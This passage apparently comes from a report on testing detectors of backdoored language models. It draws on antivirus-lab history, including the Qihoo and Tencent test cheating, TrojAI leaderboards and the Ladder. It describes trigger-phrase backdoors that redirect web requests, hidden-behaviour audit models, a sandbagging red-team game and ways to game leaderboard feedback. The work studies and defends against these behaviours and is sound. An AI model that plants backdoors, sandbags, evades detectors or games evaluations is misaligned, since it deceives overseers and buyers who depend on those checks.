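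Real detectors differ less dramatically, but their ranking can still change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small model to write code. Some copies had a backdoor that made the code send its web requests to a different host when a trigger phrase appeared. A script compared each copy's weights with the original's and listed, on one page, the words fine-tuning had affected most. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read the page and estimated the chance that the copy did something security-relevant that nobody had asked for. Bulut also wrote four simpler programs that scored the same pages, and compared all five detectors on 47 backdoored and 320 clean models.

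| Reader of the page | ROC-AUC | Backdoors caught at its own threshold | False alarms at its own threshold | Backdoors caught at the language model's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.968 | 40 | 7 | 40 |
| Trained ranker | 0.945 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Host-word rule | 0.929 | 40 | 26 | 36 |
| Combined script | 0.919 | 33 | 1 | 37 |
| Largest score | 0.838 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The language model has the highest ROC-AUC, but when both have a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, the trained ranker catches just as many backdoors. The order of the host-word rule and the combined script also reverses at that rate, though they differ by only one model.

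The readers' own thresholds make a much bigger difference. Bulut fixed them before building the test set, and chose the programs' thresholds to raise no false alarms on an earlier set of clean models. At its threshold, the program that looks only at the largest score caught nothing, despite a ROC-AUC of 0.838. Ranking detectors by ROC-AUC gives developers no reason to work on the threshold, which a buyer needs to judge a single model.

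To match the false-alarm rates, Bulut had to set the programs' thresholds on the test models, which favours the programs, as Bulut acknowledges. It is better to set thresholds on separate clean models and report the resulting false-alarm rate on the test models. This requires many clean models, since a 1% false-alarm rate on Bulut's 320 clean models is only about three false alarms.

### Verdicts that are neither yes nor no

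If an antivirus product leaves the decision to the user and the machine is then infected, the result is neither a hit nor a clear miss, and AV-Comparatives gives half credit for it. In AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test July-October 2024* (2024), the formula is

protection rate = % blocked + ½ · % user-dependent

A question about a harmless file or site likewise counts as half a false alarm. AVG wrongly blocked four harmless items and asked about 12 more, which gave it a false-alarm score of 10. This was below the average of 13, so AVG kept its award level. If questions had counted in full, it would have scored 16 against an average of 14 and dropped a level.

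Giving half credit when a product asks the user what to do is a guess about what users would click. AV-Comparatives tells readers that they can count these cases either way, and its *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026) still lists them separately, which lets readers do so. But under this formula, a product that asked about every file would get a protection rate of at least 50% without recognising any malware.

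Model detectors can hedge in the same way. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, describes a scanner with three verdicts. On a first set of eight models, it called the three backdoored ones "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". It did not call any model "clean", and the same was true of a larger set:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
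| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If "suspicious" counts as a pass, the scanner has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0%. If it counts as an alarm, both rates are 100%. If it counts as half an alarm, they are 90% and 50%. In this set, a "suspicious" verdict was a sign that the model was clean, since every clean model received that verdict but only one in five backdoored models did.

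A detector can also decline to answer. Bulut mentions an audit of 103 unmodified public models in which one language model auditor flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. Its false-alarm rate was about 1%, but it cleared none of the models. When Bulut's own reviewer got no page to read, it gave a probability of 50 out of 100 in all 20 trials. Only scores above 50 counted as alarms, so all 20 trials counted as passes. If the rule had been "50 or more", all 20 would have been alarms.

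Testers should publish the whole table of verdicts and give no half credit for a middle verdict such as "suspicious". Instead, they can calculate the detection and false-alarm rates twice, first counting only "backdoored" as an alarm and then counting "suspicious" as one too. A missing verdict should be counted with "suspicious", because the owner still doesn't know whether to use the model. Tanveer's scanner would then get credit for naming four backdoors without a false alarm, and buyers would also see that it never cleared a model.

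### Grading open answers

An investigator agent describes what it thinks the model hides, and that description has to be checked. In AuditBench, a language model judges whether any of the agent's ten guesses matches the planted behaviour.

The limit of ten guesses helps agents that produce many ideas. Suppose a cautious agent names the right behaviour first in 40% of runs and otherwise never finds it. An inventive agent names it first in 20% of runs, but includes it among its ten guesses in 60%. The cautious agent scores higher if the limit is one guess, and the inventive one scores higher if it is ten. An auditor with time to follow up ten leads may prefer the inventive agent, while a buyer who wants a single answer needs the cautious one. Testers should have agents rank their guesses, and report the success rate for both the top guess and the whole list.

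More guesses also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts a wrong guess 2% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong guesses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An agent that never found anything would then have a success rate of about 18% with ten guesses, compared with 2% with one.

Vague guesses are harder to grade. "The model tells users what they want to hear" is roughly true of 12 of the 56 AuditBench models: those that always flatter, those that defer to mistaken users, and those that praise only Anthropic's researchers. A lenient grader might accept the guess for all 12, but a strict one would reject it for the last group because it doesn't mention that only those researchers are praised. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a borderline case in which the agent read that a model became more enthusiastic as conversations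 went on, took this for sycophancy, and missed the planted behaviour, though another grader might have been more generous.

Bulut asked the reviewer to answer in a fixed form so that a script could check the answers instead of a language model. The reviewer had to state what the fine-tuned model replaced, added or removed, where it did so, and which rows of the page supported this. All 40 correct alarms on the main backdoor came with a correct description. On models whose backdoor added a web request, the reviewer raised an alarm for six of 15 but described the change correctly for only one. If testers had counted only alarms, they would have missed that the other five were right for the wrong reason, or at least for a reason that wouldn't help anyone find the backdoor.

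A fixed form works better for a narrow class of backdoors than for hidden objectives. For hidden objectives, testers should write down before the test what a correct answer must contain, including any condition under which the behaviour appears. They can measure how often the grader wrongly accepts a guess by giving it guesses about one model paired with the behaviour of another. People should also grade a sample of the answers without knowing which detector produced each one.

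### How much evidence the models provide

Each behaviour in AuditBench appears in four of the 56 models. An agent that recognises it in one of the four will probably do better on the other three as well, so the models provide less evidence than 56 unrelated ones would. For n models in groups of m, the usual correction is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if models that share a behaviour are no more alike than any others, and 1 if their results are always the same. With ρ = 0.5, the 56 models carry about as much information as 56 / 2.5, or 22, independent ones. For a detector that succeeds on half the models, the margin of error grows from about 13 percentage points to 21.

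The value 0.5 is only an assumption, but the correlation in AuditBench is probably not small. With chat alone, the agent nearly always found the concern for animal welfare but usually missed the habit of deferring to users.

Repeated runs don't solve this. AuditBench's 16 runs per model add up to 896 for each set of tools, but still on the same 56 models. If r is the number of runs per model and the models are independent,

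variance of the average = (variance between models + variance between runs / r) / n

Repeating runs reduces only the uncertainty in a score that comes from chance within a run. In Bulut's study, that uncertainty seems to have been small. The reviewer read 31 of the pages a second time and gave the same verdict on each. It had wrongly flagged seven ordinary clean models, and it flagged five of them again when its instructions changed to permit a particular redirect. Bulut concludes that a false alarm depends more on the page than on chance in a single review. For a detector like this, testers learn more by adding a model than by repeating a run. Investigator agents vary much more from one run to the next, so testing them requires both more models and repeated runs.

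Some of Bulut's 47 backdoored models were also related, with up to three sharing a random seed, and with it a trigger phrase and a draw of training tasks. To account for this, Bulut drew 16 seeds at random from the 16, with repeats allowed, and calculated the detection rate on the models that used them. Over 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the detection rates ran from 73% to 96%. An ordinary interval that treats the models as independent is about 72% to 94%, so the shared seeds made little difference to the interval.

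The models' shared behaviour mattered far more. All 47 had the same kind of backdoor, a redirect to an address ending in ".invalid". The reviewer caught 14 of 16 models that redirected to a destination not used in designing the page, but none of the 12 in which the backdoor changed a single character of the host name. The 47 models are therefore closer to one example than to 47 as evidence about backdoors in general, and the interval of 73% to 96% applies only to the kind of backdoor they shared.

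### Comparing detectors on the same models

When two detectors examine the same models, testers should compare them model by model. For each of the 47 backdoored models, Bulut gave the language model the page about the weights and, separately, a page made by running the original and fine-tuned models on six coding tasks. The language model caught 40 with the weights page and 46 with the coding page. It caught 39 both times, seven only with the coding page, and one only with the weights page.

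The 39 models say nothing about which page is better, so the comparison rests on the other eight. If the pages were equally good, each of those eight would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to one, in either direction, is

2 · (1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 0.07

This is McNemar's exact test. By the usual 5% standard, a lead of six models out of 47 does not establish that the new page is better.

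The calculation assumes that the models are independent. If the models come in groups, testers can resample whole groups, as Bulut did with the seeds, and calculate the difference between the two detectors each time. Testers also need a stricter significance threshold when they make many comparisons. Twenty equally good detectors form 190 pairs, so a 5% threshold would produce up to nine or ten false differences on average.

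Antivirus laboratories give products with nearly equal results the same award. The test laboratory AVLab recommends giving products with similar results the same rating in *We are changing the certification thresholds in the Advanced-In-The-Wild Malware Test*, because a product may simply have been lucky with the samples. AV-Comparatives sorts products into clusters by their protection rates and considers those in a cluster equally effective, provided that they raise fewer false alarms than average. Products with more false alarms lose award levels. F-Secure tied for the best protection rate in the 2024 test, but its 45 false alarms put it two levels below the top. According to AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026), seven of 20 products shared the highest award in the test for February to May 2026.

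Clusters still need boundaries, and these can separate products that the test results don't reliably distinguish. In 2024, ESET missed 4 of 471 threats and was in the top cluster, while Kaspersky missed 6 and was in the next one down. No matter how many threats both products missed, McNemar's test could not give a p-value below 0.5, so the data provide no real evidence that ESET was better.

For model detectors, testers could give the top grade to the detector with the highest detection rate at the agreed false-alarm rate, and to every other detector that a paired comparison doesn't show to be worse. They could then repeat this with the remaining detectors for the next grade. They should also publish the interval for each difference, because detectors may share a grade only because the test was too small. With five backdoored models, a detector that caught all five would share the top grade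 with one that caught none, since there is a one in 16 chance of a five-to-nothing split between equally good detectors.

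## Detector developers who fit their product to the test

In spring 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin caught two large Chinese vendors improving their test results in ways that didn't help their customers. Qihoo 360 gave the laboratories a different configuration from the one most of its users had. Tencent submitted the same product its users had, but had tuned it to score well in the tests.

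### Qihoo's borrowed engine

The engine is the part of an antivirus product that recognises malware, and vendors often license one from a competitor. Qihoo's product had four engines, including one from Bitdefender and Qihoo's own, called QVM. On 20 April 2015, an article on a platform owned by Baidu, one of Qihoo's rivals, accused Qihoo of cheating in AV-Comparatives' tests. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) reports that this article prompted AV-Comparatives to investigate and that the other two laboratories then joined the investigation.

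The laboratories compared the products Qihoo had submitted with those it offered in its main markets. Their joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, reports that every submitted product had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could tell, the versions generally available to users had the opposite settings. Users could change these settings, but most people never do, which is why most tests require the defaults.

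Qihoo at first admitted only to smaller changes. It had turned on detection of cracked software and key generators, and directed the product's cloud queries to servers nearer the laboratories. After several more requests, Qihoo confirmed that the engines differed too. The laboratories then revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

Qihoo said that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the products and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it left the outside engine off in the public version because most of its users had less powerful devices. It also called the tests outdated and too closely based on the habits of Western users. One of its examples, reported by Computerworld, was popular Chinese add-ons that the laboratories flagged as malware but Qihoo considered harmless. Qihoo then withdrew from the tests.

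The first point would be a good defence if it were true, but it is hard to reconcile with the laboratories' statement that they had to ask several times. Slow devices are a good reason to give users a lighter product, but the tests should then use that product. The complaint about Western standards may have had some merit, but it is irrelevant to which engine was running.

It is less clear how much the switch helped. The laboratories said that the public configuration would protect users considerably less well and probably raise more false alarms. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360*, a list of the product's results over the years, supports the first claim for October 2017. That month, the default engine got 1 point out of 6 for protection, while the configuration with engines from Bitdefender and another vendor, Avira, got 4. But in December 2014, a version listed as using QVM got 5.5 points, as many as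 Qihoo's other product in that test. Even if the switch made little difference, the published results described a configuration that most users didn't have.

### Tencent's list of test programs

Qihoo responded to the investigation by accusing Baidu and Tencent of the same thing. The laboratories found settings named after test laboratories in all three companies' products. They found no evidence that these gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and accepted their explanations. But AV-TEST then checked its speed tests, which measure how much an antivirus product slows down a computer, and found a different problem with Tencent.

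Andreas Marx of AV-TEST explained the discovery in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. Tencent's product had become suspiciously faster from one month to the next. It contained a list of the programs AV-TEST used for the speed test, and it skipped any file with one of those names, such as "AcroRd32.exe", Adobe's PDF reader. Some of the programs were fairly obscure, and every month the list grew to include exactly the ones in the next test. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, Tencent's product became much slower.

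Renaming was a good experiment because a file's name should not affect whether it needs scanning. It also showed why the list was dangerous, since malware could avoid a scan by using one of the listed names.

John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said in The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) that keeping a test secret from Tencent was very difficult because its software sent so much data back to the company. The three laboratories revoked Tencent's awards for 2015 and announced stricter controls on everyone who took part in their tests.

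### Testing the version that users get

Some people thought the laboratories were partly to blame. In the comments on Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*, a reader who had developed antivirus software 25 years earlier argued that testers should never accept a product from its vendor, but should download the public version and give the test files random names. Another reader replied that AV-Comparatives did download products from official websites.

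Downloading the product would not necessarily have exposed Qihoo, because some of the versions with the Bitdefender engine turned on were, according to the joint statement, in seemingly public sections of Qihoo's own websites. Testers should therefore get a product as an ordinary customer in its main market would, without telling the vendor, and keep the default settings. If the vendor wants a stronger configuration tested, testers can list it as a separate product, as AV-TEST did with Qihoo's in 2017. The vendor must then advertise each result only for the configuration that produced it. AMTSO's *Reader beware when test results are used in marketing* calls it bad faith to promote one product with another's results without disclosing the difference.

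The developer of a model detector could just as easily submit a stronger version than the public one. It might draw a hundred times as many samples from the suspect model, or run its investigator agent on a better language model. Testers should download the public release themselves, or open an ordinary account if the detector is an online service. They should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) of any program they test, so buyers can check that they have the same version.

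Many research detectors have no public release. For these, testers can ask the developer for permission to publish the submitted program along with its results. If the developer refuses, the testers should state that the results apply to a version nobody else can get.

None of this would have caught Tencent, because its list was in all recent public versions of its products. To catch something similar in a model detector, testers can change details that should not affect the verdict, such as the names and dates of the model files, and run the detector again. They also need to stop the detector from sending information about the test models to its developer.

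### Overfitting without cheating

Tencent must have known what its list was for, but a developer can also fit a detector to a test without meaning to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds on the same test models and keeps the one with the best score, or chooses the limits for clipping probabilities the same way. Some of the improvement will be real, but some will come from overfitting to chance features of those models and will disappear on new ones.

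Penalties do little against overfitting, because developers may not realise that they have done it. Testers have to prevent it by limiting what developers can learn about the test models. TrojAI put a lot of effort into this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran its tests, and describes the procedure in NIST's *Submission* and NIST's *System Architecture*:

1. NIST published a set of training models, labelled as backdoored or clean, and each team used them to develop its detector.
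2. The team packed the detector and all the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on any suitable machine, and shared it with NIST.
3. The team could first try the container on a few public models, with a limit of 30 minutes, to find programming errors.
4. For the real test, NIST ran the container on a machine without a network connection and gave it the secret test models one at a time. The container had to return a probability for each. It had 36 hours for the whole set, and any missing answer counted as 0.5.
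5. NIST suppressed all other output from the container, which could otherwise have revealed details of the secret models. It posted the team's scores on a public leaderboard.
6. The team had to wait for a set time before NIST would run another container.
7. In most rounds, NIST also ran the most successful containers on a holdout set, a second collection of secret models that developers had received no scores on.

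The holdout set is meant to catch a detector that a developer has fitted to the test set through repeated submissions. Such a detector should do noticeably worse on the holdout models.

The first round, in 2020, had 100 test models and 100 holdout models. To succeed, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465, about half what it would get by always answering 0.5. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists the holdout results of five detectors that met this target on the test models. Three met it again, scoring between 0.22 and 0.28, but the other two scored 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the teams collectively had not overfitted the test set, because several detectors had also passed on the holdout set.

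That conclusion seems right for the three that passed. The other two could have been overfitted, or they could have scored well by chance the first time. Their margins of error were about 0.12, too wide for the holdout results to show which.

### What TrojAI found about overfitting

TrojAI's evaluators later examined this more carefully by running the detectors from the fourth round, which used image classifiers, on that round's 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. A detector that does much better on the training models than on the test models has overfitted the training set. If it also does much better on the test models than on the holdout models, its developers have probably learned something about the test set from their scores.

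The evaluators often found detectors that did much better on the training models than on the secret test and holdout sets. For example, the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team began with a poor detector, then submitted three that did very well on the training models but badly on both secret sets. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on the secret sets, and was good enough to beat the round. In the examples they examined, the evaluators did not find that detectors did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set.

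The evaluators also ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on each other's models. All three rounds used image classifiers, but the triggers and training differed. The detectors transferred unevenly. One team's third-round detectors did well on third-round models but poorly on second-round and fourth-round models. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did better over time. None of its third-round detectors worked well on fourth-round models, but some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on second-round models and reasonably on third-round models.

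Developers can specialise in this way even when the test set is secret, because they can learn from the public training models how the testers make all the models in a round. NIST's *Results* therefore warns that its leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset used and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

The encouraging evidence against leaks from the test set comes from a single round, which tested detectors on hundreds of secret image classifiers. TrojAI's two detection rounds on large language models had test sets of only 12 and 136 models, and no holdout set. NIST therefore could not have checked in the same way whether developers had fitted their detectors to those test sets.

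### How repeated submissions inflate a score

Small test sets are a problem because a developer who submits often enough will eventually get a good score by luck. Suppose that k detectors guess at random on n models, half of them backdoored. Let Aᵢ be the accuracy of detector i, the share of models it gets right. Each detector has an expected accuracy of 0.5, but the best of them will usually do better. For any positive number λ,

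exp(λ · E[max Aᵢ − 0.5]) ≤ E[Σ exp(λ(Aᵢ − 0.5))] ≤ k · exp(λ² / 8n)

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards and because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. The second is a standard bound, due to Hoeffding, for the average of n coin tosses. Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(8n ln k), which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives

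E[max Aᵢ] ≤ 0.5 + √(ln k / 2n)

The table shows this upper limit on the expected accuracy of the best guesser.

| Number of tries | 12 models | 136 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

For 50 tries, the actual averages are somewhat lower than the limits, about 0.81 with 12 models and 0.60 with 136. Successive versions of a real detector also tend to make the same mistakes, so the best of 50 versions would benefit less from luck than the best of 50 separate guessers. Even so, 80% accuracy on 12 models means very little if it is the best of dozens of tries.

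Developers can raise their score more than luck alone would if they use earlier scores to plan later submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to do this in competitions where participants submit lists of answers. A participant submits many random lists, keeps those that get more than half the answers right, and then submits the majority answer to each question. Each kept list agrees with the truth slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The inflation then grows with √(k/n) instead of √(ln k / n). The final list scores well on the leaderboard but is no better than guessing on questions that did not count towards the score.

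Running a detector in a sealed container doesn't stop its developer from fitting it to the test. The container could compute a number from each model's file and use it to choose a random but repeatable answer. The developer could then combine the containers that scored well.

TrojAI's feedback would have allowed an even quicker method. Besides the overall scores, NIST sent each team its counts of hits and false alarms at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A dishonest team could have submitted a container that sorted the models into 100 groups by a number computed from each file and reported a different probability for each group. From the feedback, the team could then have worked out how many backdoored and clean models each group contained. A second container could have repeated the sorting and given each model its group's more common label. With 136 models, it would have been right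 about 80% of the time without examining any model for a backdoor.

There is no sign that any team did this. A holdout set would have exposed it, because the groups' labels would have been useless on new models. But testers should still return only what a team needs, which for the secret models is one rounded overall score. Developers can get as much detail as they like from the public models.

Testers can also limit the number of tries directly. The Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic competition in 2022, had 1,000 networks in its test set. Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* says that teams could submit five times a day on a separate validation set but only five times in total on the test set. Trojan Detection Challenge's *Test phase has started* explains that the organisers also hid the test scores until submissions closed, so teams could not use one score to improve the next entry.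 Each team's best entry counted, which still rewards luck a little, but the best of five random guesses on 1,000 networks would beat chance by at most three percentage points on average.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that changes a participant's score only when there is a real improvement. The leaderboard stores the lowest error rate R that the participant has achieved so far, and the organisers choose a step size η. When a new submission has an error rate r,

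- if r < R − η, the leaderboard shows r, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and this becomes the new R;
- otherwise, the leaderboard goes on showing the old R.

For example, if the step is 0.05 and the best error rate so far is 0.30, a submission with an error rate of 0.27 leaves the displayed score at 0.30, while one with 0.24 changes it to 0.25. A participant who submits many random variations mostly sees the same number and learns very little about the test set. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test examples, the error of the displayed score grows at most with the cube root of ln(kn)/n, so extra submissions do much less damage than on an ordinary leaderboard.

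The step η is hard to choose before a competition, so they also give a version that calculates the step from the submissions. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item, and accepts it if the average improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If two versions of a detector disagree on 26 of 136 models, for example, the new one must be right on at least 16 of those 26 for the leaderboard to change.

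Blum and Hardt tried their voting attack on an ordinary leaderboard and on the Ladder, with 4,000 answers counting towards the score. The ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly wrong as the number of submissions grew, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. They also used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a real photo competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The ranking was almost the same as the original, so the Ladder did no harm, but that competition had little overfitting to prevent.

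The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful when the test set is tiny. With 136 models and 50 submissions, its formula gives an error bound of about 0.4 even without the constant factor, while random guessing already has an error rate near 0.5. The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed to keep the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Testers should therefore count all entries from one organisation together. TrojAI required each team to name a contact at its institution, which would make this easier.

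Honest developers can't see small improvements either. This seems acceptable if they have enough public models, but for language models they may not, since TrojAI's two detection rounds came with only 11 and 12 training models. Testers who can produce a few more models may do more good by adding them to the public set than by refining the leaderboard.

The best way to protect the final ranking is to base it on a holdout set and run each finalist on that set once. A detector that reached the final by luck then gets no benefit from that luck.

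### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also mislead buyers by testing several versions and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several models privately on Chatbot Arena and choose which score to make public. On this website, people compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. Meta had 27 private models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

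Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to measure the effect of luck. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is well within the margin of error of about 20 points for each copy, but a company that published only the higher rating would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

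Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the experiment with identical copies is easy to understand, and the argument doesn't depend on who made it. If scores vary at all by chance, the best of several will on average be higher than a single score from the same model.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private models, and limit how many private models each company can test at once, for example to three. TrojAI's leaderboard already listed all submissions as well as each team's best. Testers of model detectors should also list every submission, state the number of tries next to each score, and not let developers withdraw a detector after seeing its result. Developers who want private feedback can test their detectors on the public models.

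Developers can still run their own tests in private and publish only the most flattering one. Buyers can discount such results, but only an independent test with a complete record shows how many attempts the developer made.

### When to publish the test models

When the test models are secret, outsiders can't check the labels, repeat the test or find out why a detector failed. They have to trust that the testers made no mistakes. But once the models are public, developers can fit their detectors to them, much as antivirus vendors prepared for the WildList.

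NIST addressed this by keeping the models secret while they were in use and publishing them afterwards. When the first round ended, it announced the release of that round's test and holdout models, along with the training models for the second round. Researchers could then examine the old results, and teams had more models to learn from. From the ninth round on, NIST also required containers to be able to relearn their settings from a new set of models, so that other people could adapt a detector to their own models.

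Testers can make later checks more convincing by publishing a fingerprint of the whole collection of models and labels before the test starts. When they release the collection, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that they haven't changed it. The fingerprint should be a single code, because developers could use separate codes for each model to recognise clean models that came from public repositories.

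The drawback is that every round needs new models, which is expensive for large language models. Testers with little money could retire part of the collection each time and keep the rest secret, but developers would gradually learn more about the part that stayed in use. Publication also shows developers, and attackers, how the testers work. If the same makers use the same training methods for the next set, developers will already know much of what makes its models detectable, so testers should also change some of the makers and methods between rounds.

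## Adversaries who adapt to the detector

Attackers can adjust their models to evade a detector, even when test models are kept secret to make it harder for developers to tune the detector to the test. From at least 2009 until 2016, a website called Scan4you charged malware authors to check their files against antivirus scanners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. It had thousands of users and, unlike legitimate scanning sites, promised not to share their files with antivirus companies. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops. Others kept selling such services. The department's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* describes an international operation that took four web domains offline in May 2025.

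An antivirus product's score on old malware samples overstates how well it protects against new malware. Vendors have had months to add signatures for the old samples, while someone releasing new malware may have checked that no leading product flags it.

### Freezing the product

Laboratories tried to measure the difference with retrospective tests, in which they stop updating a product on a certain date and then test it on malware that first appeared afterwards.

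AV-Comparatives froze 20 antivirus products on 10 February 2010 and tested them on two sets of samples. *On-demand Detection of Malicious Software* (2010) used about 1.2 million samples collected by 3 February, and *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) used 27,271 samples that appeared between 11 and 18 February. The median detection rate fell from 97.5% on the older samples to 50% on the new ones.

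| Product | Older samples | Samples from the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Trustport | 99.1% | 63% |
| Microsoft | 96.3% | 59% |
| Avira | 99.3% | 53% |
| Symantec | 98.6% | 43% |
| PC Tools | 98.7% | 17% |
| Kingsoft | 81.8% | 11% |

Symantec and PC Tools were practically tied on the older samples, but Symantec caught two and a half times as many of the new ones. Microsoft was among the bottom six on the older samples and tied for fourth on the new ones. (The table leaves out McAfee, Panda and Trend Micro, which could query their vendors' servers in the first test but not in the second. Panda's rate on the older samples was 99.2% with that help and 73.3% without it.)

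The test measures protection only in the gap before an update arrives, and real products update at least daily, so the low figures don't mean that half of all new malware got through to users. The test also scanned the files without running them. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), the testers also ran the files that the scans missed, and the 12 products stopped between 47% and 99% of 1,463 new samples.

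Critics complained that these tests cut products off from their cloud services. AV-Comparatives called the complaint a marketing excuse. By the time it had collected and checked the samples, the vendors' servers would have blacklisted most of them, so a test with the products connected would not have measured protection against unknown malware. That is a good reason to disconnect the products, but the critics were right that the results leave out the cloud services most home users have.

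Even the cut-off date does not clearly separate new files from known ones. When AV-Comparatives checked vendors' records to exclude files that were already known, it found that some vendors had seen certain files months or years before others.

Virus Bulletin made the comparison in a single test. It used three sets of samples from the three weeks before vendors submitted their products and a fourth from the week after (*11 out of 26 anti-virus products fail VB100 certification*, 2009).

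### How mixed dates inflated published results

Academic researchers often mixed old and new samples without noticing the problem. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-examined classifiers trained to tell malicious Android apps from harmless ones. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are right, with recall R, which is the detection rate:

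F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The usual procedure splits the apps at random into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. A classifier tested this way has usually been trained on relatives of each malicious app, including some that appeared later. When Pendlebury and colleagues instead trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the F1 of DREBIN, a well-known classifier, fell from 0.91 to 0.58, and that of another, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

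They propose three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- The malicious and harmless samples must come from the same period. Otherwise, a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use. MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.65 when the periods differed, twice its realistic score.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the dates in the right order. This is hardly an achievement, since a program that flagged every app would score 0.95.

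The first two rules apply directly to model detectors. If all the backdoored models in a test are fine-tunes of an old Llama model and all the clean ones are fine-tunes of a newer model, a detector can succeed by recognising the base model. The third rule matters less if testers report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because neither depends on the proportion of backdoored models in the test.

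To compare how well classifiers last, Pendlebury and colleagues define the area under time, or AUT. If f(x₁), …, f(x_N) are a classifier's scores in N successive periods,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})]/2

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. This is roughly the average score over the whole time, and a perfect classifier would get 1. Over 24 months, the AUT of F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a third classifier based on deep learning. The scores in the original papers would have put MaMaDroid first.

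AUT doesn't show when the decline happens. A classifier that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three periods has the same AUT as one that scores 0.6 each time. DREBIN did better than the deep learning classifier in the first few months, so someone who retrains often might prefer it. But *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, finds that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

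### Why newer models are not enough

Testers could follow the same procedure with language models by freezing a detector and trying it on each new batch. Khilar did this on a small scale, writing down a fixed rule for reading weights before building new triggers. Using the rule, Khilar identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two kinds of model. This is good evidence that the rule wasn't fitted to those triggers. But Khilar also designed the triggers, and none of the 14 backdoors was meant to escape detection.

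Antivirus laboratories didn't have to make their own adapted samples, because criminals produced them every day. Nobody has a comparable supply of backdoored language models from real attackers, so a newer batch may contain none designed to evade the detector. Testers have to ask somebody to build such models. Some recent detector papers, Khilar's among them, report that an informed adversary could defeat the method they propose. Developers who check for this weakness would get no credit for doing so in a test without such an adversary.

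### Two opposed teams

In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues put three or four people on each side. The red team built five models and chose the tests on which the blue team would see them perform. The blue team then gave a probability that each model was hiding its abilities.

A referee enforced the rules. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given its password, to show that it still had the ability. A benign model could not score more than five points below the model it came from. The red team could train its models against the kind of text-based checks it expected, but not against detectors that read internal activity. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, with evidence that the referee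 found clear enough.

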